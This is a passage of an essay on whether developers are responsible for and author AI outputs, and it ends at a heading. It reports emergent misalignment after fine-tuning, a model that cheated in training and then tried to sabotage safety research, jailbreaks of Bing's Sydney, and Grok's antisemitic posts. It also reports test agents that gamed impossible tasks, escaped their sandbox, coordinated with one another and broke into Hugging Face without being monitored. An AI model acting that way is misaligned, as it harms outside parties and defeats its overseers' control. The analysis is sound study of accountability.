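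The model learned about villainous characters in OpenAI's pretraining, so the answer would still be an effect of what OpenAI did. But other people retrained the model before it gave that answer. These researchers seem to count as intervening agents, though a defender of developer authorship might deny it because they wanted only insecure code, whereas a thief who retrains a stolen model to defraud pensioners wants the frauds. If a man lends his neighbor a ladder and the neighbor accidentally puts it through a window, the neighbor broke the window, even though neither of them meant to. OpenAI is more involved than the lender, because it sells fine-tuning as a service and runs the resulting models on its own computers, so the action may be partly OpenAI's, but it is hardly OpenAI's alone.

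A proper test of whether outputs are their developers' acts needs a case in which the developer did the fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tuned its own assistant in January 2025 on a large collection of code, failed to notice that most of it was insecure, and released the model, which then gave a user the advice about the hitman.

Companies have already had similar surprises with models they use internally. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request, for use in its own evaluations. The model suggested suicide unprompted, which OpenAI had not known. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans mentions unintended malice in Anthropic's internal models of the same type. He also describes a deliberate experiment in which Anthropic let a model learn to cheat during nearly realistic coding training. The model then tried to sabotage safety research.

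### Matthias and the responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias published the best-known argument for excusing the imaginary company. Johnson (2014) quotes it at length in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* to reject it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Some machines learn, so the rules that govern their behavior are not ones that their makers fixed.
2. The people who make and operate these machines therefore cannot fully predict or control what they do.
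3. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a result only if that person could have known about it and controlled it.
4. So it is not fair to hold the makers or operators responsible for what these machines do.
5. Nobody else is in a position to take the responsibility, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

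Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning while they operate, so their behavior might change during use. The weights of the fine-tuned GPT-4o did not change while it answered questions. Its trainers could not predict its behavior from the training data, but they could examine the finished model for as long as they liked before anyone used it. The fish recipes show that examination can miss things. Still, being unable to predict a model's behavior before testing it is a weaker excuse than being unable to discover that behavior.

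Some critics deny that responsibility requires control. As Johnson reports, they point to strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation for harm it could not have prevented. That is a good answer to who must pay, but Matthias could accept it and still insist that nobody deserves blame.

Johnson herself replies that whether a gap arises depends on "human choices not technological complexity". People decide whether to build machines that nobody understands, whether to release them, and whether to excuse their makers when something goes wrong, and a society can make the last decision independently of the others. She uses "responsibility" here to mean accountability, a duty to explain oneself to people who are entitled to an explanation and may impose consequences. The imaginary company could owe the woman an explanation for an answer it could not have foreseen. But a company can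 explain itself fully and have a good excuse, so making somebody answer for a machine does not guarantee that anybody is to blame. Johnson also allows that people could choose to hold nobody responsible, though she favors human responsibility because it keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe. Her point about choices matters more when a developer knows that a system is unpredictable and releases it anyway.

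Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four gaps. Matthias's is a gap in culpability, where something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The second is a gap in moral accountability, for example when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that a machine helped to make. The third is a gap in public accountability, when citizens cannot find out why a government agency made a decision. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, where the people who build or use AI do not recognize their duty to prevent harm or cannot fulfill it. Even if the imaginary company were not culpable for the advice about the hitman, it might still have neglected its duty to look for problems before releasing the model.

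Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap existed before learning machines. In large bureaucracies and companies, many people have long contributed a little to harms for which nobody was clearly at fault. They think AI adds new versions of the problem and makes it worse, because opaque systems make it harder to show that anyone intended, foresaw or controlled the result.

Peter Königs, another philosopher, asked in 2022 when responsibility gaps really occur and why we should worry about them if they do. In the case of the imaginary company, if nobody could have foreseen the advice and the company had taken every sensible precaution, the right verdict may be that no one is to blame, as it is after many ordinary accidents.

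### From blame to authorship

Matthias and his critics disagree about who, if anyone, is responsible for what a learning machine does, but none of them needs to deny that the machine's behavior could be somebody's act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci even describe the people in a culpability gap as "acting wrongly" while having a legitimate excuse, and people need an excuse only for something they have done.

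A critic who wants to use Matthias's argument against developer authorship has to add a premise, such as that a result is not an agent's act when the agent could neither predict nor control it and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it.

Thalidomide is a good test of the critic's added premise. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it in late 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. A doctor who gave it to a patient in 1959 could not have known about the danger, and she had no control over what the drug did once her patient had taken it. Few people would blame her. But she did give her patient a dangerous drug, and if she later said that somebody else must have done it, or that nobody did, she would be wrong, though the critic's premise implies otherwise.

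The imaginary company likewise intentionally ran a service that answers people's questions, and in doing so unintentionally gave a woman dangerous advice. If an output was unforeseeable, its developer didn't intentionally author it, but this doesn't refute the other two versions of the claim.

The original researchers are another counterexample. They did not foresee that their model would praise Nazis, and by their account nobody else had either. They still made the model, and nobody has suggested that they should lose credit for the discovery because it surprised them.

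A critic might respond that the doctor's drug was only a chemical, whereas a malicious character came between the company and its advice. The word "persona" does suggest that somebody new had entered the conversation, but the "toxic persona" is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers can strengthen or weaken by changing α. It also seems to derive partly from fiction, and treating it as a second author of the advice would be like treating a villain as a second author of a novel.

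The model as a whole might still be an agent, whatever we think of its personas. Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence of this than cheating is. A model that cheats at least moves toward a high score by different routes, while the insecure-code model might answer the same question by suggesting a hitman one time and giving sensible advice the next. In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues wrote that it is hard to claim that such a model has any goals. Its unpredictability does not show that it is an agent, since things that are not agents, such as the weather, are also unpredictable.

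### How long the excuse lasts

Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on what people could have known at the time. A doctor who prescribed thalidomide to a pregnant woman in 1963 could not have claimed ignorance, as a doctor in 1959 could, because doctors had since learned that the drug caused birth defects. What people could have known about emergent misalignment also changed quickly.

The researchers published their first paper in February 2025. In a public talk on April 23, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 and also appeared in reasoning models. In June, OpenAI published its own study, which described how to detect the effect and how to reverse it with little additional training, so OpenAI could not plausibly claim ignorance of the problem after that. Quanta Magazine (2025) described the finding to general readers in August. By the time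 the researchers' article appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, any company that trained language models had either known for months that narrow training can have broad effects or had not been following the research.

Developers still can't say in advance which fine-tuning data will cause misbehavior. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked leading models to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on given data would noticeably increase a given type of misbehavior. On a set of questions for which half the answers were yes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as random guessing. A forecasting system that the researchers built reached 69.7%. It combines a model's reading of the data with information such as how often each type of misbehavior had appeared in earlier experiments.

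Even if developers removed everything malicious from the training data, they would still need to predict how a model will behave. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports an experiment in which a model was trained only to express unusual aesthetic preferences. Afterwards, 5.9% of its coherent answers to the usual questions counted as misaligned. The rate is low, and Evans doubts that such results should be called emergent misalignment. But they make it harder for a developer to claim that a model was safe because its training data looked harmless.

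A developer today can therefore foresee this kind of behavior, though usually not the specific outputs. That is enough to require the developer to test a model after fine-tuning, and the fish recipes showed that the tests should include questions that resemble the training data. If the developer skips these tests and the model recommends a hitman, it is no excuse that nobody could have predicted the exact words.

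The change in what people know is also a problem for the view that unforeseeability settles whose act an output is. Suppose that two companies make the same mistake with the same insecure code, one in January 2025 and the other in January 2026, and their models give two women the same dangerous advice. The second company is more to blame, because it could have read about the danger. But if the first company's ignorance meant that the advice was not its act, the second company's advice would be its act only because other people had published a paper in the meantime. A much more natural view is that both companies gave dangerous advice and only the first has a good excuse.

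## Bing's "Sydney" and Grok: conduct drawn out by users and by instructions

Neither of those women did anything to invite the dangerous advice. But sometimes a user pushes a chatbot into misbehaving, and its developer can say that the user caused the output. Microsoft said something similar in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot insulted some testers and declared its love to another. Elon Musk said it about Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, when it posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. But xAI had also written instructions that helped to produce those messages, whereas nobody had told Bing to be hostile or to declare love.

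### Sydney, February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on February 7, 2023, and opened it to people on a waiting list. Screenshots of strange replies soon appeared online. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes one in which a user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and insisted the year was 2022. When the user disagreed, it told them to admit they were wrong and apologize, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

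Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had the best-known conversation with Bing, which lasted two hours on the evening of February 14. In *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), which the *Irish Times* reprinted, he says he pushed the chatbot on purpose. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of our personality we hide, and asked Bing about its own. Bing replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be powerful and alive. When it then described engineering a deadly virus, a safety filter apparently deleted the message.

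After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. He had not asked for this and tried to change the subject. Sydney told him that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could be "prompted/provoked" into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it. But the Associated Press found that Bing became defensive after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes,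 according to Arab News' *Is Bing too belligerent?* (2023). Bing later compared the AP's reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder.

On February 17, Microsoft announced in another *The new Bing & Edge* post that it was limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Such a limit can reduce hostile replies without changing the model, because a model's earlier replies influence its later ones, so one hostile exchange makes another more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a hostile reply start at 1 to 10,000 and double with each tense exchange. The chance of a hostile reply would be about 0.3% after five exchanges and about 77% after fifteen.

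### Grok, July 2025

Grok answers users' posts in public on the social network X. According to xAI, an update to the code around Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, unexpectedly restored old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt. The company deleted the offensive posts and apologized on July 12.

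To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. These pointed to three lines in the instructions, quoted by Willison (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." The third instructed it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its other values and to reinforce any leanings the user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

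### Jailbreaks, packed glasses and frozen balls

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are possible because safety training mainly makes unwanted answers less likely in conversations like those it covered. The model usually keeps much of its ability to write such answers, and a conversation that differs enough from the training examples can draw them out. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

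Philosophers call a disposition masked when something prevents it from showing without removing it. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a fragile glass in packing material. The glass is disposed to break when struck, but the packing would keep it from breaking. Examples like this count against the simple theory that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions.

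Some of Microsoft's measures differ from packing a glass, which keeps it from breaking when it is struck. The turn limit keeps the model out of the long conversations that triggered the behavior, and the filter deleted the message about the virus only after the model had written it. Neither measure changed the model's weights, so the disposition remained.

Safety training changes a model's weights, which makes it harder to say whether the training has masked a disposition or removed it. Some philosophers think that only something outside an object can mask its dispositions. In their view, a glass would not be fragile if something in the glass itself always kept it from breaking. Lauren Ashwell argues against them in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010). Her example is a poisonous berry whose skin nobody can digest. People can swallow the berry whole without harm, but it is still poisonous,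 because it would harm them if they peeled it first. If she is right, a model can be disposed to hostility even though its own training usually keeps the hostility from showing, and a jailbreak is a way of getting around that training.

Other philosophers, including Sungho Choi, deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. On this view, Microsoft could say that Bing, while limited to five turns, had no disposition to hostility. But it would have to add that Bing was disposed to hostility in longer conversations, and anyone thinking of raising the limit would need to know that.

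A bad output does not always show that a model was disposed to produce it. A rubber ball will shatter if someone makes it cold enough before striking it, but that does not make it fragile. If a user has to go to extraordinary lengths to extract an insult, the insult may show only that the model can produce one. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, can explain the difference. They hold that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which those conditions hold. A glass is fragile because it would break in many of the situations in which somebody might strike it, while the ball would break in very few.

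Nobody can say exactly what proportion of possible cases is enough, and the theory's critics doubt that we can count them at all. Still, an ordinary conversation that goes wrong is better evidence of a disposition than an unusual one. If the screenshot is genuine, the quarrel about *Avatar* is better evidence than the replies to Roose's questions about a shadow self, because people use search engines to look up film times. A jailbroken model's compliance with a harmful request is weaker evidence than the insecure-code models' malicious answers, which nobody had requested.

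### Does masking a disposition disown it?

A developer that masks a model's disposition, by preventing the behavior it would otherwise produce, shows that it knows or suspects something about the model. The more specific the mask, the more it shows. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety work, describes tests before release in which experts tried to make the system misbehave, and filters for text about violence, self-harm and other dangers. A developer can take such general precautions without expecting a particular problem. The turn limit is more revealing. Microsoft introduced it because it had learned that long sessions produced replies in the wrong tone, so after February 17 it could not say that it was unaware of the problem.

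Microsoft may have known much earlier. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts a complaint that Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. Gupta reported that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with another robot. When told that Gupta might report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were real, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney, which it had been testing in India since late 2020, was a forerunner of the new Bing.

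According to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), the company had spent months adjusting its models to stop aggressive replies like these. If that is right, Microsoft released Bing after trying and failing to fix the problem, and could have foreseen this kind of hostility. But it may have believed the adjustments had worked. A complaint on a forum also may not reach the people who approve a launch, and the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta seemed unaware of what was happening.

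Microsoft's executives gave different impressions of what they had expected. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is plausible for the chatbot's declaration of love to Roose, but its hostility had apparently already appeared in a small trial. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice-president, told NPR that the company had not expected conversations that lasted for hours and became personal. But he answered "Absolutely" to his own question of whether it had expected a handful of cases to go wrong, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023).

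Masking a disposition, like any other attempt at correction, therefore suggests that the developer was not aiming at the behavior, but it doesn't make the behavior somebody else's. American federal courts generally do not let an injured person use repairs made after the injury to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs. Under that rule, plaintiffs in some lawsuits could not use Microsoft's limit on conversation turns to show that it had been careless, but the rule does not address whose act an insult was.

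### When a user breaks the chain

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, contains the best-known account of how one person's act can cut off another's responsibility for a result. Suppose I wrongly block a path, so you have to walk beside a canal. If you fall in, I have caused your injury. But if a passer-by throws you in, we would naturally attribute the injury to him, even though you would not have been there if I hadn't blocked the path.

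Honoré states the principle in his 2005 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also called *Causation in the Law*. An earlier act does not count as the cause of a result if a later act explains the result and was either abnormal or deliberately designed to bring it about. He thinks we need some such limit to have achievements and failures of our own. Without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible.

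The encyclopedia's current entry on *Causation in the Law* sets out what English and American courts require before a person's intervention breaks the chain of causation. The person must act after the defendant and contribute significantly to the harm, from a motive the defendant did not supply. He must be highly culpable, which usually means intending the harm, and carelessness is not enough. He must also be a responsible adult acting voluntarily and not under threat.

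A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain a racist speech, and then publishes it, meets all these conditions. Davidson's generous version of the accordion effect would still count the publication among the things the developer did. Hart and Honoré's doctrine gives a reason not to count it, because the user chose to have the speech written and to publish it, even though the developer trained a model that could write it.

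A developer might still have to pay for the harm. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case of 1948, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief took some jewelry. The court held the decorator liable because he had a duty to guard against theft, but that did not make the theft his own act.

Roose is a harder case because he deliberately tried to draw out this kind of response, asking about dark fantasies to see what Bing would say. But he was hardly culpable, and Microsoft had given him part of his motive. It had opened Bing to testers, and it thanked them for "really testing the capabilities and limits of the service". A company that invites people to look for the limits of its product can't reasonably treat someone who finds them as an outsider who interfered.

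The declaration of love is easier to attribute to Microsoft. Even if Roose's questions broke the causal chain for the dark fantasies, they did not break it for the declaration, which he had neither sought nor welcomed. Microsoft could reply that a two-hour conversation is abnormal, which is the other way to break the chain in Honoré's account, but anyone who offers the public a chatbot should expect some long conversations. By Microsoft's own figures, only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. However, Mehdi put the number of testers at about a million, and if each had just one chat, 1% would be 10,000 long conversations.

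The person who asked about *Avatar* did nothing that could break the causal chain from Microsoft to Bing's reply. Correcting Bing about the date helped set off the scolding, but turning the key can also help set off a fire in a faulty car, and the manufacturer cannot call that an intervention. The scolding was therefore Microsoft's unintentional act, if no other agent came between the company and the reply. Microsoft's phrase "prompted/provoked" blurs the difference between this user and those who try to provoke the chatbot. Everyone who uses a chatbot prompts it, but few try to provoke it, and fewer still want the particular reply they get.

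Honoré acknowledges that critics find the doctrine too vague to settle disputed cases. They say judges who apply it are really deciding who should bear a loss, and ought to say so. That may be good advice about compensation, but it does not determine whose act something was.

### Grok's instructions and the model underneath

Musk's first explanation, on July 9, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If some people baited Grok because they wanted to see it praise Hitler, they nearly meet the conditions for breaking the chain. Others may have posted something hateful and received a hateful reply. They did not design Grok's replies, though they might deserve blame for their own posts.

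Even the users who deliberately baited Grok are a weak excuse for xAI, because Grok's instructions had told it to reflect the tone of the posts it answered. Some legal theorists hold people responsible for a harm if it is the kind of harm that made their conduct risky. The obvious risk of telling a chatbot to match people's tone is that it will match a hateful one. Microsoft had shown this risk in 2016, when it released the chatbot Tay on Twitter (now X) and quickly withdrew it after it began answering users with racist and sexist messages. Grok also posted in public, so many people who read its messages had done nothing to provoke them.

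Somebody at xAI wrote the three lines on purpose, but that does not show that xAI intended Grok to obey them in July. xAI said the lines were out of date and that an update had restored them by accident. Similarly, a manager whose computer resends last year's order chose the words but did not mean to send them again. If xAI had restored the lines deliberately, it would have matched users' tone intentionally. But it would have praised Hitler intentionally only if it had also wanted that result or, on some views, had known that the lines would produce it.

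So Grok's antisemitic posts were xAI's unintentional acts, and the case for this is stronger than for Sydney's insults, because an instruction to reflect people's tone leads more directly to a hateful reply to a hateful post than Bing's training does to an argument about what year it is.

xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, disagreed about how much of the conduct came from the model itself. The company's apology, which Wccftech quotes in *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*, described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "mechahitler" and the opposite political extreme. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but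 there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the trained model that the instructions steer. Blaming a stray update is less embarrassing for xAI than blaming its model, so Musk's admission deserves more weight than the company's denial.

Both statements contain some truth, because they answer different questions. The old instructions best explain why Grok behaved so much worse on July 8 than a few days earlier, and xAI's experiments support this. But the instructions can't fully explain why Grok praised Hitler. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a talk-show host could follow all of them by being blunt, chatty and rude. Finding out how much the model contributed would require giving the same lines and posts to other models, but the experiments xAI described changed only the instructions.

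Even that test would not show what share of the conduct came from the training and what share from the lines, because their effects multiply. Suppose that Grok gave a hateful reply once in 100,000 times without the lines and once in 100 with them, while a better-trained model did so once in 10 million times without them and once in 10,000 with them. The lines would make hateful replies 1,000 times as common in either model, and Grok's training would make them 100 times as common as in the better-trained model, with or without the lines.

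ChatGPT offers a rough comparison for Sydney. It ran on similar OpenAI technology but was much less likely to insult people, as the AP noted. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, inferred that Microsoft had removed OpenAI's safeguards. The difference could also have come from the model, since Microsoft later revealed that Bing used GPT-4, which was newer than the model behind ChatGPT at the time. If Narayanan was right, Microsoft exposed users to the hostility by removing those safeguards. If he was wrong, some of the hostility came from a disposition the model had acquired in OpenAI's training, and Microsoft was not the model's only developer.

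xAI can't share the authorship in that way, because it both trained Grok's model and wrote its instructions. How much of the conduct each contributed matters more for deciding what xAI should have fixed. Removing the old lines took away what had set off the outburst, but on Musk's account it left a model that was still difficult to keep away from extremes. After July 12, xAI could not have called another such outburst unforeseeable, even if Grok's new instructions were faultless.

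## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Microsoft and xAI, OpenAI could not point to users who had provoked its models. OpenAI had set the agents' tasks, run them on its own computers and switched off some of its usual safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable, although developers more often cite unpredictability as an excuse.

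### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

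Many agents given impossible tasks tried to cheat, as earlier models had on coding tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that made contact with one another and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The attack was useless even as a way to cheat. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct codes, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

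OpenAI quotes one agent whose reasoning included the line "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". The agent paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Other agents declined to join the intrusion, and one called it "clearly unethical".

METR's investigators worked from records that OpenAI gave them. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's counts are therefore approximate, but California relies on the same figure of 700.

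Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, KQED reported. The company found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it made the connection on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

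### Testing a model without releasing it

The agents were being tested and were not serving the public. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator who summarized METR's findings under the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Strictly speaking, developer authorship covers only released models, but it is easy to extend to a prototype. A company runs a test as intentionally as it launches a product, and on Davidson's account, it may also have done what follows from either act.

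In one respect, the case for treating the attack as OpenAI's act is stronger than it would be with a released model, because no customer or user came between OpenAI and the attack. Other people's security mistakes helped the agents, but under Hart and Honoré's doctrine, carelessness is not enough to break a causal chain, and none of those people wanted a break-in. That leaves the agents themselves as the only possible intervening actors.

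OpenAI also can't easily claim that the behavior persisted despite its efforts to correct it, because during testing it left off safeguards that would probably have helped. When it later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, it found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI had a good reason for leaving some of the safeguards off. It wanted to know what the model could do at its most capable, so that it could decide what protections a release would need. But that reason justifies testing an unrestrained model only if the model can't reach anyone outside the test, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

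The reason also doesn't apply to monitoring, since watching an agent need not make it less capable. This makes the lack of monitoring harder to defend than the lack of restrictions. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That somewhat overstates what the monitors could have done at the time, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the attack.

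### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

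The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured, and deliberately left out protections it gives its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble for weeks while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop these practices, restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The orders probably matter more, unless the court counts violations differently, such as by the number of people misled.

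The figure of 80 comes from the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua adds that, by the state's account, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total is limited evidence that OpenAI had warning before the July attack, because some of the incidents may have happened after it, and OpenAI may have discovered others only when it later reviewed its records. The total is better evidence that the danger continues, which a court would need to know before ordering OpenAI to change its practices.

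OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI takes such behavior seriously and has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta repeated his charges in a newsletter on November 22, accusing OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have answered the complaint in court yet.

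### Unpredictable models and a foreseeable attack

The state alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", yet it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and even "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture. These statements are consistent if the first concerns particular events and the others concern a type of event. An event is foreseeable in kind if someone could expect an event of that type, and foreseeable in instance if someone could expect that particular event. A fire insurer, for example, knows that some houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

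The difference is especially large when a test involves many agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its test environment. OpenAI could reasonably expect any particular agent not to escape. But if 10,000 agents act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Real agents are not independent. Copies of one model tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers that figure, but an agent that finds a way out may also tell the others.

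Negligence generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole open and surrounded it with paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child might play with the lamps and get burned, even though the explosion was not.

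*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided the following year, shows that the outcome can depend on how broadly a court describes the kind of accident. A factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The obvious danger was a splash, but nobody was splashed. A minute or two later, an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt, burning a man who was standing nearby. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and the man lost his case.

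OpenAI's lawyers might say that the attack on Hugging Face was like the eruption. OpenAI could certainly have expected its agents to cheat, since METR and others had reported that earlier models did. But hundreds of agents working together to break into another company goes far beyond one model gaming a coding task. Even an expert who helped investigate the attack published an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

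OpenAI's records weaken the comparison with the eruption. According to its technical report, one of its teams saw unauthorized internet access and messages between agents in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

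By then, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents trained to hack would escape the test environment and misuse whatever they could reach. To know what precautions to take, it did not need to predict that they would reach Hugging Face or that 700 of them would take part, because the precautions against one agent attacking an unknown company are much the same as those against hundreds attacking a known one. On this evidence, the attack was more like the boy's burns than the eruption.

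OpenAI's public reply may even help the state, because if every major lab had identified the problem, so had OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* supports the factual part of the reply, since METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But a company can be negligent even if its competitors are no more careful. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry them, but the judge, Learned Hand, observed that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is some evidence of reasonable care, so OpenAI can fairly raise the point in mitigation, but it can't show that the attack was unforeseeable.

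### Was OpenAI reckless?

Recklessness is worse than negligence because it requires awareness of the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They need not know what form the harm will take. A man who fires into a crowd is reckless even if he does not know whom he will hit.

So a developer that says "we never know what it will do" may be admitting to the awareness that recklessness requires. But unpredictability alone is not enough, since letting an unpredictable kitten into the garden isn't reckless. Knowing that an unpredictable system might do serious damage and may be able to get out is very different from merely not knowing what it will do next. The charge therefore depends on the rest of the sentence, where the state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could often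 take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions".

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the suit as alleging recklessness, though neither of its two legal claims is for recklessness as such. The evidence so far better supports negligence. The June 27 decision to let the test continue looks bad, but it was reckless only if the staff who made it realized that agents might attack outsiders. They may have thought the trouble was confined to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages between agents meant. A company can have all the relevant facts without any one person recognizing the risk.

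The repairs in July count against recklessness too, since people who disregard a risk don't usually spend two days trying to reduce it. But OpenAI repaired the environment without changing the model's tendency to look for ways out, so it shouldn't have been surprised if the model found another. Like other failed corrections, the repairs show that OpenAI knew about the danger as well as that it was concerned. Internal messages showing what managers believed when they restarted the tests could change this assessment in either direction.

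### Does the attack have to be OpenAI's act?

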